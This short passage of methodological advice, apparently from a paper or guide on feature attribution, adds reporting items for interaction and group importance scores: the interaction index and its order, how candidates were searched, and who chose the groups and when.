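The checklist is for single-feature scores, so a report on combinations needs a few more entries. It should name the interaction index and the highest order it covers, because a three-way effect looks different in a list that stops at pairs. It should say how the search chose its candidates and which contexts it tried, so readers know which interactions the search could have missed. For group scores, it should state who chose the groups and whether they did so before seeing any results.
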